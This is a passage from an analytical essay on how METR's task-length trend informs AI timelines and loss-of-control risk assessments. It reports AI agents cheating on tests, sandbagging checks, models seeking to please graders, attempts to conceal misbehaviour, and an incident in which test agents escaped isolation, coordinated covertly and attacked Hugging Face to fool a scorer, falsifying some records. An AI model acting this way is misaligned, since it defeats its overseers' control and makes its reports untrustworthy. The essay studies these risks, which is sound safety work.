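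A preliminary update in July raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of that increase may come from the method, since counting each prediction separately, instead of first averaging within categories, had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the August version also left out older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was the scenario's prediction that the best AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

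Even so, *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, has come closer to events than most forecasts, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated how the slower pace would change its dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost all intellectual work, during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing and research staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

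## How assessments of autonomy risk use the same trend

In August 2025, Greenblatt used GPT-5's time horizon to estimate when AI would automate AI research, and METR used it to argue that GPT-5 did not yet pose a dangerous level of autonomy risk, the part of loss-of-control risk that depends on what an AI can do without human help. METR reasoned that a model that fails most tasks longer than a few hours could not manage a project as long and difficult as escaping human control.

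### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the abilities that a given harm would need. An assessor who builds one on time horizons reasons as follows:

1. The harm requires an AI to complete tasks of at least a certain length and difficulty.
2. The model's time horizon is well below that length.
3. At the rate horizons are growing, no model will close the gap before the next assessment.
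4. So the risk of this harm is low until then.

An assessor can make this argument without knowing anything about the model's aims, which are much harder to test than its abilities.

Assessors can use the forecasters' formula to work out how long the gap will take to close. But forecasters use central estimates because they want the most likely date, while assessors want to be confident that the gap won't close before the next assessment. Assessors should therefore use the lowest plausible requirement, the highest plausible horizon and the fastest plausible growth. For example, Kokotajlo's one-year requirement for an Automated Coder is a best guess, and a safety argument that relied on it would fail if the true requirement were a month.

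### GPT-5: a margin of one more step

OpenAI published METR's findings on GPT-5 in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. METR spent three weeks on the evaluation and considered three threats:

- GPT-5 might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
- It might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage further AI development.
- It might be capable of rogue replication, which means acquiring the resources it needs to run without people, keeping them and evading shutdown.

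METR tentatively found all three threats unlikely and judged that its conclusions held "with some margin". It thought they would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's, so another such improvement would raise it from two and a quarter hours to nearly three and a half. This would take about four months at a seven-month doubling time, and about two and a half at the post-2023 rate. The system card does not give the horizon at which each threat would become worrying, so readers could not tell how much further the horizon would have to grow to reach that point.

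METR needed a margin because by the time a model is tested before release, the company's staff may already be using it internally and thieves may already have stolen it. If METR had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before METR got access. An assessment therefore has to cover the models that a company is still developing.

OpenAI's own tests showed similar limits in GPT-5. One consists of 20 research and engineering problems that each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest of any model so far.

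METR soon saw a weakness in how it had stated the margin. Saying that risk will stay low if abilities improve only a little is close to circular, because an assessor needs to predict how much they will improve. METR stated the margin in months in its next assessment.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: six months ahead

That assessment, in November 2025, covered OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR kept two of the three threats, the tenfold speed-up of research and rogue replication, and treated them as precursors of an AI takeover. It argued that if AI systems can do neither, the risk of takeover is probably low. METR left out sabotage inside AI companies because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover and thought a convincing answer might need much closer work with the developer. This omission was substantial because an agent that already works inside a company can do damage there without first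 acquiring its own computers, so a short horizon is less reassuring about sabotage.

The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon about 30 minutes. The first figure fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, so METR treated the model as an ordinary step along the curve. It then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
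2. It extended each sample forward from a date 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model in-house.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

The worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

About half of the gap between the measured horizon and the worst case comes from uncertainty about the model METR had just tested. The worst case, 13 hours 25 minutes, is 2.3 doublings above the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but only 1.2 doublings above the top of the model's confidence interval. A more precise measurement would have lowered the worst case even if growth had been just as fast.

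| | GPT-5, August 2025 (OpenAI) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | tenfold speed-up of AI research; deception and sabotage; rogue replication | tenfold speed-up of AI research; rogue replication |
| 50% horizon (95% interval) | 2 h 15 min (65 min to 4 h 30 min) | 2 h 42 min (75 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Period covered | one more improvement like that from o3 to GPT-5 | six months |
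| Projected worst case | not stated | 13 h 25 min by April 2026 |
| Horizon judged too short for the harm | not stated | 20 hours, for both threats |

### Why 20 hours seemed too short

To complete the argument, METR had to show that a model with a 20-hour horizon could not cause either of the two harms. It began with tasks that would take a software engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game after only interacting with it. A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail such tasks more than half the time. METR asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to write two programs that would take an engineer this long, one that advises when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each.

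Speeding up research tenfold would require automating engineering almost completely. If checking an AI's code takes a tenth of the time it would have taken to write, a programmer cannot work more than ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding the code would take more than a tenth of the time in at least some areas. An agent that still failed a fifth of day-long tasks would need its code reviewed in this way.

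An agent attempting rogue replication would face people trying to stop it, such as police and fraud-prevention teams. METR expected this to require much more complex operations and much greater reliability than its tests did. It also noted that agents did better on benchmarks than in messier settings. For example, models that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

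METR's best evidence for the gap between tests and practice was a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers, described in its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August. Developers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19% longer to finish their tasks but believed the tools had made them faster. But METR's February 2026 progress report described newer data suggesting that recent models did speed developers up. The raw data probably understated the speedup, because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to accelerate.

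None of this evidence measures how either harm depends on the horizon. METR's figure of 20 hours was an expert judgment, like the required horizons in timeline forecasts. It was a more modest judgment because METR had to decide only that 20 hours was too short, while a forecaster has to estimate what horizon would be sufficient.

### Could the test have understated the model?

The argument also depends on the measured horizon being close to the model's real ability. METR checked several reasons it might be too low. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of the interval, 17.4 hours, was still below the bound.

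A model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. METR looked for signs of this in 81 records of runs that included the model's reasoning and found none. Its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning in an earlier test, so the result is some evidence against sandbagging, but the sample was small. METR also argued that the model was too unreliable to mislead it in a sophisticated way without leaving evidence. This argument would be circular if it relied on the same test that the model might have faked, so METR used projections from earlier models, which put the 80% horizon below two hours.

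METR's assessment also relied on OpenAI's statements that no one had suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting the results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also could not rule out that a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

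METR also might not have been able to tell from the task suite when a model reached 20 hours. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Both figures are below the level at which METR's argument would no longer hold.

### When the margin ran out

Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes 2.9 doublings. Leading models would have done this in about 20 months, by July 2027, at the first paper's doubling time, and in ten and a half months at the latest rate. The reassurance would therefore last only a little over half as long under the newer trend, even though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself had not changed.

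By early May 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, above the 13 hours 25 minutes it had projected as OpenAI's worst case for April. The Decoder pointed out that the figure was unstable because only five of the suite's 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so the measurement doesn't refute it, but it does show why an upper bound for one company is a poor guide to the whole industry, where loss of control could begin at any leading developer. METR's November 2026 estimate of about one working week is twice the 20-hour bound, though it comes from a different suite.

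A horizon above 20 hours removes one reason for thinking that a model is safe. It doesn't show that the model can replicate on its own or speed up research tenfold, because METR argued only that shorter horizons were too short for either. Without that reason, an assessor should estimate the risk from the other evidence, and the estimate may be higher than before.

### What assessors relied on next

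In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not rely on its measurement of the model's time horizon, because the estimate changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was treated. In November 2025, that factor had been 1.4. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research.

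In the earlier assessments, METR measured a model, checked that it was on trend and then extrapolated. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the trend to help decide how capable the model was. That is sensible when no better measurement exists, but it means the new model can't also be used as evidence that the trend has held. METR still considered limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match its developers' intentions. It expected alignment to become more important as models improved.

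Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made an inability argument without using a time horizon. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research because the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate.

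The lowest probability that a respondent could choose was "<50%" within three months, which is far from "very low". Five of the 16 respondents gave other answers at first. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 respondents had given an answer below 50% and one had never answered the question directly. METR recommended a larger survey with an option such as "<1%". METR itself agreed with the conclusion based on outside evidence, including its evaluation results and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science.

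METR also questioned whether dangerous acceleration of AI research requires as much ability as Anthropic assumed. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up greatly. A model that cannot replace researchers might therefore still cause dangerous acceleration. The same objection applies to any argument that a model cannot cause a harm because it cannot fully automate the work involved.

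METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November describes a plan to switch from assessing one model at a time to assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals. These assessments would combine capability tests and extrapolation with evidence of AI's real-world effects and information from the company. In May 2026, METR published the first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

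The evidence on abilities in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June included six benchmarks, information on how the companies used their agents, and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and another was to work out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

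METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. This is still an inability argument, but a narrower one than in 2025. It depends on what the agents can do against a company's defences, which task length measures poorly. This time METR also used the trend as a warning. Because abilities were growing so fast, it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

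METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three questions about each developer:

- Do incidents inside the company show signs of misaligned AI, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse?
- Could the company's agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- How much is AI automation speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

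An assessor cannot answer any of these questions from a time horizon alone. Task length is relevant to what agents might do unaided and how much research they can take over, but the answers also depend on the company's monitoring, its training methods and the pace of its work.

### From task length to acceleration

Assessors connected long tasks with automated research from the start. In March 2025, the month it published the first horizon paper, METR advised the US government on its AI Action Plan. METR listed "long-horizon autonomy", automated AI research and the ability to subvert human control among the capabilities that would amplify risks from AI. It also recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their own research.

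OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, called High and Critical. OpenAI judged that GPT-5 fell short of High, using its own tests of software engineering and machine learning, and reported METR's time horizon alongside them. In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical. Both organizations used the time horizon as one piece of evidence among several, and neither used a fixed number of hours as the cutoff.

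*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold based on the speed of progress in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. To meet the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI," Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

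The second condition matters because a curve can steepen for other reasons. The time horizon now doubles almost twice as fast as in METR's first paper, but much of that change came in 2023 and 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. If progress became twice as fast as it has been since 2023, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65. The horizon data do not show that, though progress inside one company could be faster than the public trend.

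Cotra's calculation suggests that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a speed-up of researchers close to the tenfold one that METR considered in 2025. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as progress continues, and Cotra puts the factor needed after several months at around ten, though she calls this very uncertain.

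In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, drawing on METR's study of the company, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The threshold marks a change in the speed of research. A company could cross it with AI systems that followed every instruction, so crossing it would not mean that people had lost control of them.

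### Three routes from horizon to risk

A longer horizon can increase the risk of losing control in three ways, and each depends on a different feature of the curve.

The danger that an AI could act alone against people trying to stop it depends on the individual model's ability, especially its reliability. If replication took ten steps in a row and a model had an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten only 11% of the time. It would do better if it could retry failed steps or run many copies, but a failed step might also alert a fraud team. METR's tests include little opposition of this kind, and METR's finding that agents are weaker at stealth suggests that the time horizon overstates how close this danger is.

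AI might also speed up AI research, so that much more capable systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them. This could happen even if the AI doing the research never disobeys anyone. METR included this threat because a rapid increase in capabilities could cause or worsen many risks if someone stole the resulting systems or handled them carelessly. METR's tasks resemble AI research more than they resemble evading the police, since much AI research is software engineering with results that a program can check. The horizon is therefore better evidence about faster research than about an AI's ability to survive on its own, although it doesn't measure research judgment.

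This second route also connects risk assessment most closely with timelines. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* noted that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. It added that, in some economic models, automated research then compresses many years of progress into months. On the November 2026 figures, a three-month project, or about 500 working hours, is 3.6 doublings beyond the present horizon. At the latest rate, models would reach it in about 13 months, although only at a 50% success rate and on the kinds of task that METR tests.

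Finally, rapid growth leaves less time to prepare safeguards, even if today's models are harmless and AI contributes nothing to research. Here the doubling time matters more than any one model's horizon. At the first paper's rate, a company that needs a year to build and test a monitoring system would deploy it on models with 3.4 times the horizon of those it was designed for. At the latest rate, they would have ten times the horizon. Assessors who repeat an inability argument every six months also have to allow for growth between assessments. The horizon they judge too short for a harm has to be at least 1.8 times the present one at the older rate, and about 3.2 times at the newer one, before allowing for measurement error.

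## What task length says about a model's aims and about oversight

A model may be able to replicate itself or automate research and still never do either against anyone's wishes. People lose control of an AI system only when it can do the harm, it tends to act against its overseers, and their oversight fails to catch or stop it. An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm, gives no reassurance once the model gains that ability.

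The time horizon measures ability. If models that finish longer tasks also tend to have more stubborn aims or be harder to supervise, each doubling of the horizon raises the risk of losing control in more than one way. Otherwise, a longer horizon removes lack of ability as a barrier to loss of control, but doesn't make models' aims more stubborn or oversight harder.

### Persistence as a kind of wanting

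Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI takeover, thinks that AIs capable of long tasks will tend to have persistent aims. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who were reassured because language models didn't seem to want anything. Those models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

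Plans keep failing in a large and surprising world. An agent that switches to a new goal at every setback won't reach its original one, so an agent that succeeds must notice each obstacle, get round it and return to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system brings about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense.

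Some evidence suggests that models that can complete longer tasks also recover better from setbacks. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read, the GPT-4 model repeated a failed action far more often than o1, which has a longer time horizon. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated with those scores at r = 0.95, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. These results are preliminary, and the high correlations may only mean that better models do better on most tests.

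Persistence alone isn't enough for loss of control. An agent that works around every obstacle to fix a bug has a want in Soares's sense, but its user supplied that want and can replace it with the next instruction. In METR's suite, the task description gives the agent a new goal at the start of each run. A one-week horizon therefore shows that an agent can often pursue a given goal through a task that would take a human a week, but not that it has goals of its own.

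To argue that persistence is dangerous, Soares adds that an agent may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. He admits he offers even less argument for this claim. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet it produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control. An AI trained on long tasks might likewise acquire a mix of goals that happened to go with success in training. It would then be very good at getting round obstacles to those goals, including attempts to shut it down.

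A reader who later reviewed the post accepted the link but named three ways the danger might be avoided. The agent might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that ahead of the task when the two conflict. Developers might design how it pursues the task so that betrayal doesn't look attractive in unfamiliar situations. Or people might stay involved instead of building fully autonomous agents. Soares's argument doesn't rule out any of these, so it is more convincing as a warning against assuming that models with long horizons will be as docile as models with short ones.

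### What training on graded tasks rewards

Reinforcement learning can give a model the wrong goal. A grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader checks for and supplying that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, no one can tell which the model is doing by observing its behaviour.

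Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership, or its users, want the opposite.
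2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task. The more the behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

They taught the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They always contrasted the grader's preferences with another party's because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

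The main subjects were checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and must then break the promise to complete its coding task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
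|---|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late checkpoint did what it had promised depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. This dependence also grew during training in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, and in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader's wishes over those of every other party as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. On two of the four main tests, however, the increase was small or uncertain.

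Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew, because they had trained each one to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but it failed three of the four tests on the model trained to please users. They also tested it on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

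The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and OpenAI's customers never used these checkpoints. The tasks were mostly short and simple, so the study shows that reward-seeking can grow with reinforcement learning, but not that it grows with task length. Reward-seeking and task length may still rise together, because the recent expansion of reinforcement learning may also explain part of the faster growth in horizons. If the same training lengthens horizons and strengthens reward-seeking, a long horizon is a sign of reward-seeking in models trained that way. A company could lengthen horizons without strengthening reward-seeking if it used better graders or methods other than reinforcement learning.

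### Cheating on the horizon tests

METR's runs also contain evidence about how models are disposed to behave. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before anyone changes its score. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. On several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, every usable run involved cheating, so METR had no data left for those tasks once it discarded the cheating runs.

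Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure adds about 4.6 doublings to its horizon, or 17 to 20 months of progress at the recent rates. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so the horizon partly measures willingness to follow the rules. A model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon, even if it could have solved the tasks honestly, and a shorter horizon makes an inability argument look stronger. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, below the 20 hours that METR had judged too short for rogue replication. METR did not rely on the 11.3-hour figure, but an assessor who took it at face value would be reassured partly because the model cheated so often.

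Counting cheating as success instead credits a model with a skill it hasn't shown. Finding the expected answer in hidden source code takes skill, which may be relevant to evading controls, but it is a different skill from building the software the task asked for. METR also thinks that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can change the cheating rate, which makes the rate an unreliable measure of a model's disposition.

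METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training the model to hide its reasoning, monitored its use inside the company, and told METR about incidents there, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

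### Long tasks done as asked

When an AI succeeds at a horizon test without cheating, it has also done what someone asked. If cheating counts as failure, an agent with a one-week horizon has a 50% chance of pursuing its assigned goal through a task that takes a human a week, without a detected breach of the rules. An agent that could not follow instructions would have a short horizon, however clever it was. On this view, horizons have grown partly because developers have become better at directing their models.

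The weakness in this view is that an agent seeking a high score would produce the same successes, and so would one that behaved well only because it expected people to be checking. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking and honest effort to look alike under those conditions. Success shows that developers can direct a model when a program checks the work, but it provides much less evidence about how the model behaves when the work is unchecked.

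Failures might be more revealing. An agent with a consistent aim of its own should go wrong in a consistent direction, while one that has merely lost its way should go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask which kind of failure grows as tasks get longer. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

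error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose an agent's code passes a certain check in 30% of attempts. The error is 0.7, the bias squared is 0.7² = 0.49 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the incoherence is 0.21 / 0.7, or 30%. For a single pass-or-fail check, incoherence always equals the success rate. An "incoherent" failure of this kind is one the agent would sometimes have avoided on another try.

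They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Across all of these, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder problems take longer, but difficulty was only part of the explanation. When they compared attempts at the same problem, those longer than the median were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate.

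Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers to a question reduces variance, but it can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

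Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. That conclusion goes further than their measurements. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise whether a model is getting safer or more dangerous. If bias squared falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, though both kinds of error have fallen. In this study, "long" means that the model produced many words or took many actions. The problems were far shorter than a working week, and the models all date from the first half of 2025.

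A more serious gap is that the software tests count any code that passes as correct. An agent that passed them by cheating in the same way every time would show no error. The researchers believe their tasks had well-specified goals, and they expect consistent errors to dominate when the training goal itself is wrong and models become more capable. Reward-seeking is an error of that kind. Their study therefore makes it less likely that a model failing at an ordinary long task is secretly pursuing something else, but it does little to change the evidence on cheating.

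### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, under weaker safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then attacked outside systems unrelated to their instructions. The main model was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

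OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part, though many may never have found the board.

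The agents most likely to look for a way to cheat were those with tasks that had no legitimate solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so they gained nothing by the attack.

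This is close to what Soares described. The agents treated isolation, missing access and the scorer as obstacles, and kept going for days. Their behavior also fits the reward-seeking results. OpenAI found that unauthorized messaging and probing of hidden files had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the probing. Some agents got in each other's way, but hundreds pursued the same end. The agents that reasoned the longest accounted for most of this behavior, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer reasoning mainly produced random failures.

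The agents' aim was nevertheless narrow. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified the record of some of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, but these falsifications were small trials of a method for fooling the automatic scorer. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, while others refused because they considered it unethical. The incident is strong evidence that models can act against their overseers' wishes in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that they have a lasting wish to escape control.

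The same model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could also fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI later repeated the test with the system prompt and scaffold that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had changed the instructions and tools without retraining the model to be less able, and a time horizon measured under one set of conditions could not have predicted the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, but that may be only because OpenAI ran fewer copies of it.

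These findings are limited because the outside investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days, covered only the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

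### Why oversight failed, and where length matters

OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents but had not switched those monitors on for these tests. This was the main failure of oversight, and it had little to do with how capable the agents were. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A team at the company had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled the first security incident in July did not know what it meant. Less than two weeks before the July tests began, METR had cited OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring as a reason for reassurance.

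Longer tasks take more work to oversee, because each run leaves more to read and a reviewer who looks only at the finished work has fewer chances to intervene. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services to study roughly 1,300 transcripts from one week. But more capable AI also helps reviewers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An assessor cannot tell from task length alone which effect will be larger, because that depends on how much of the work a company monitors and whether its monitors are reliable.

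One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Overseers could see much of what happened because the agents wrote down their reasoning. But written reasoning is already an incomplete record of what drives a model's actions. In tests of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%.

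A model's no-CoT time horizon, the length of task it can complete without writing out any reasoning, bears directly on this problem. The longer it is, the more planning the model could do without its overseers seeing it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour because the model solves nearly the whole test suite. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the best models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

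GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week with written reasoning, at least 60 times its probable horizon without it. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of task. It suggests that the model still needs to write down its reasoning for most long projects, which gives overseers something to read. But the horizon without written reasoning has also grown faster than forecasters expected, and an agent on a long task could make many shorter decisions without recording why.

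## When one measurement may support two conclusions

METR's curve of task length can be evidence for both short timelines and loss of control, and using it for both is not in itself a mistake. An observation supports a hypothesis when the observation is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the hypothesis is false, and one observation can meet that condition for two hypotheses.

How strong the support is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, rely on this form of Bayes' theorem:

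odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of a hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. An improbable hypothesis can gain strong support and still be improbable, because the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

Anyone who wants to use the curve for both questions therefore has to check that the ratio is above 1 for each. Double counting is a separate problem, which occurs when someone updates more than once on the same observation as if each use were new evidence.

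### One cause with two effects

One observation often bears on two hypotheses because both depend on the same underlying fact. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events tend to occur together and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Once we know whether that cause occurred, we learn nothing more about one event by observing the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings a storm, so a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but doesn't cause it. If the pressure has fallen but the barometer is faulty and hasn't moved, a storm is just as likely. Philosophers say the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

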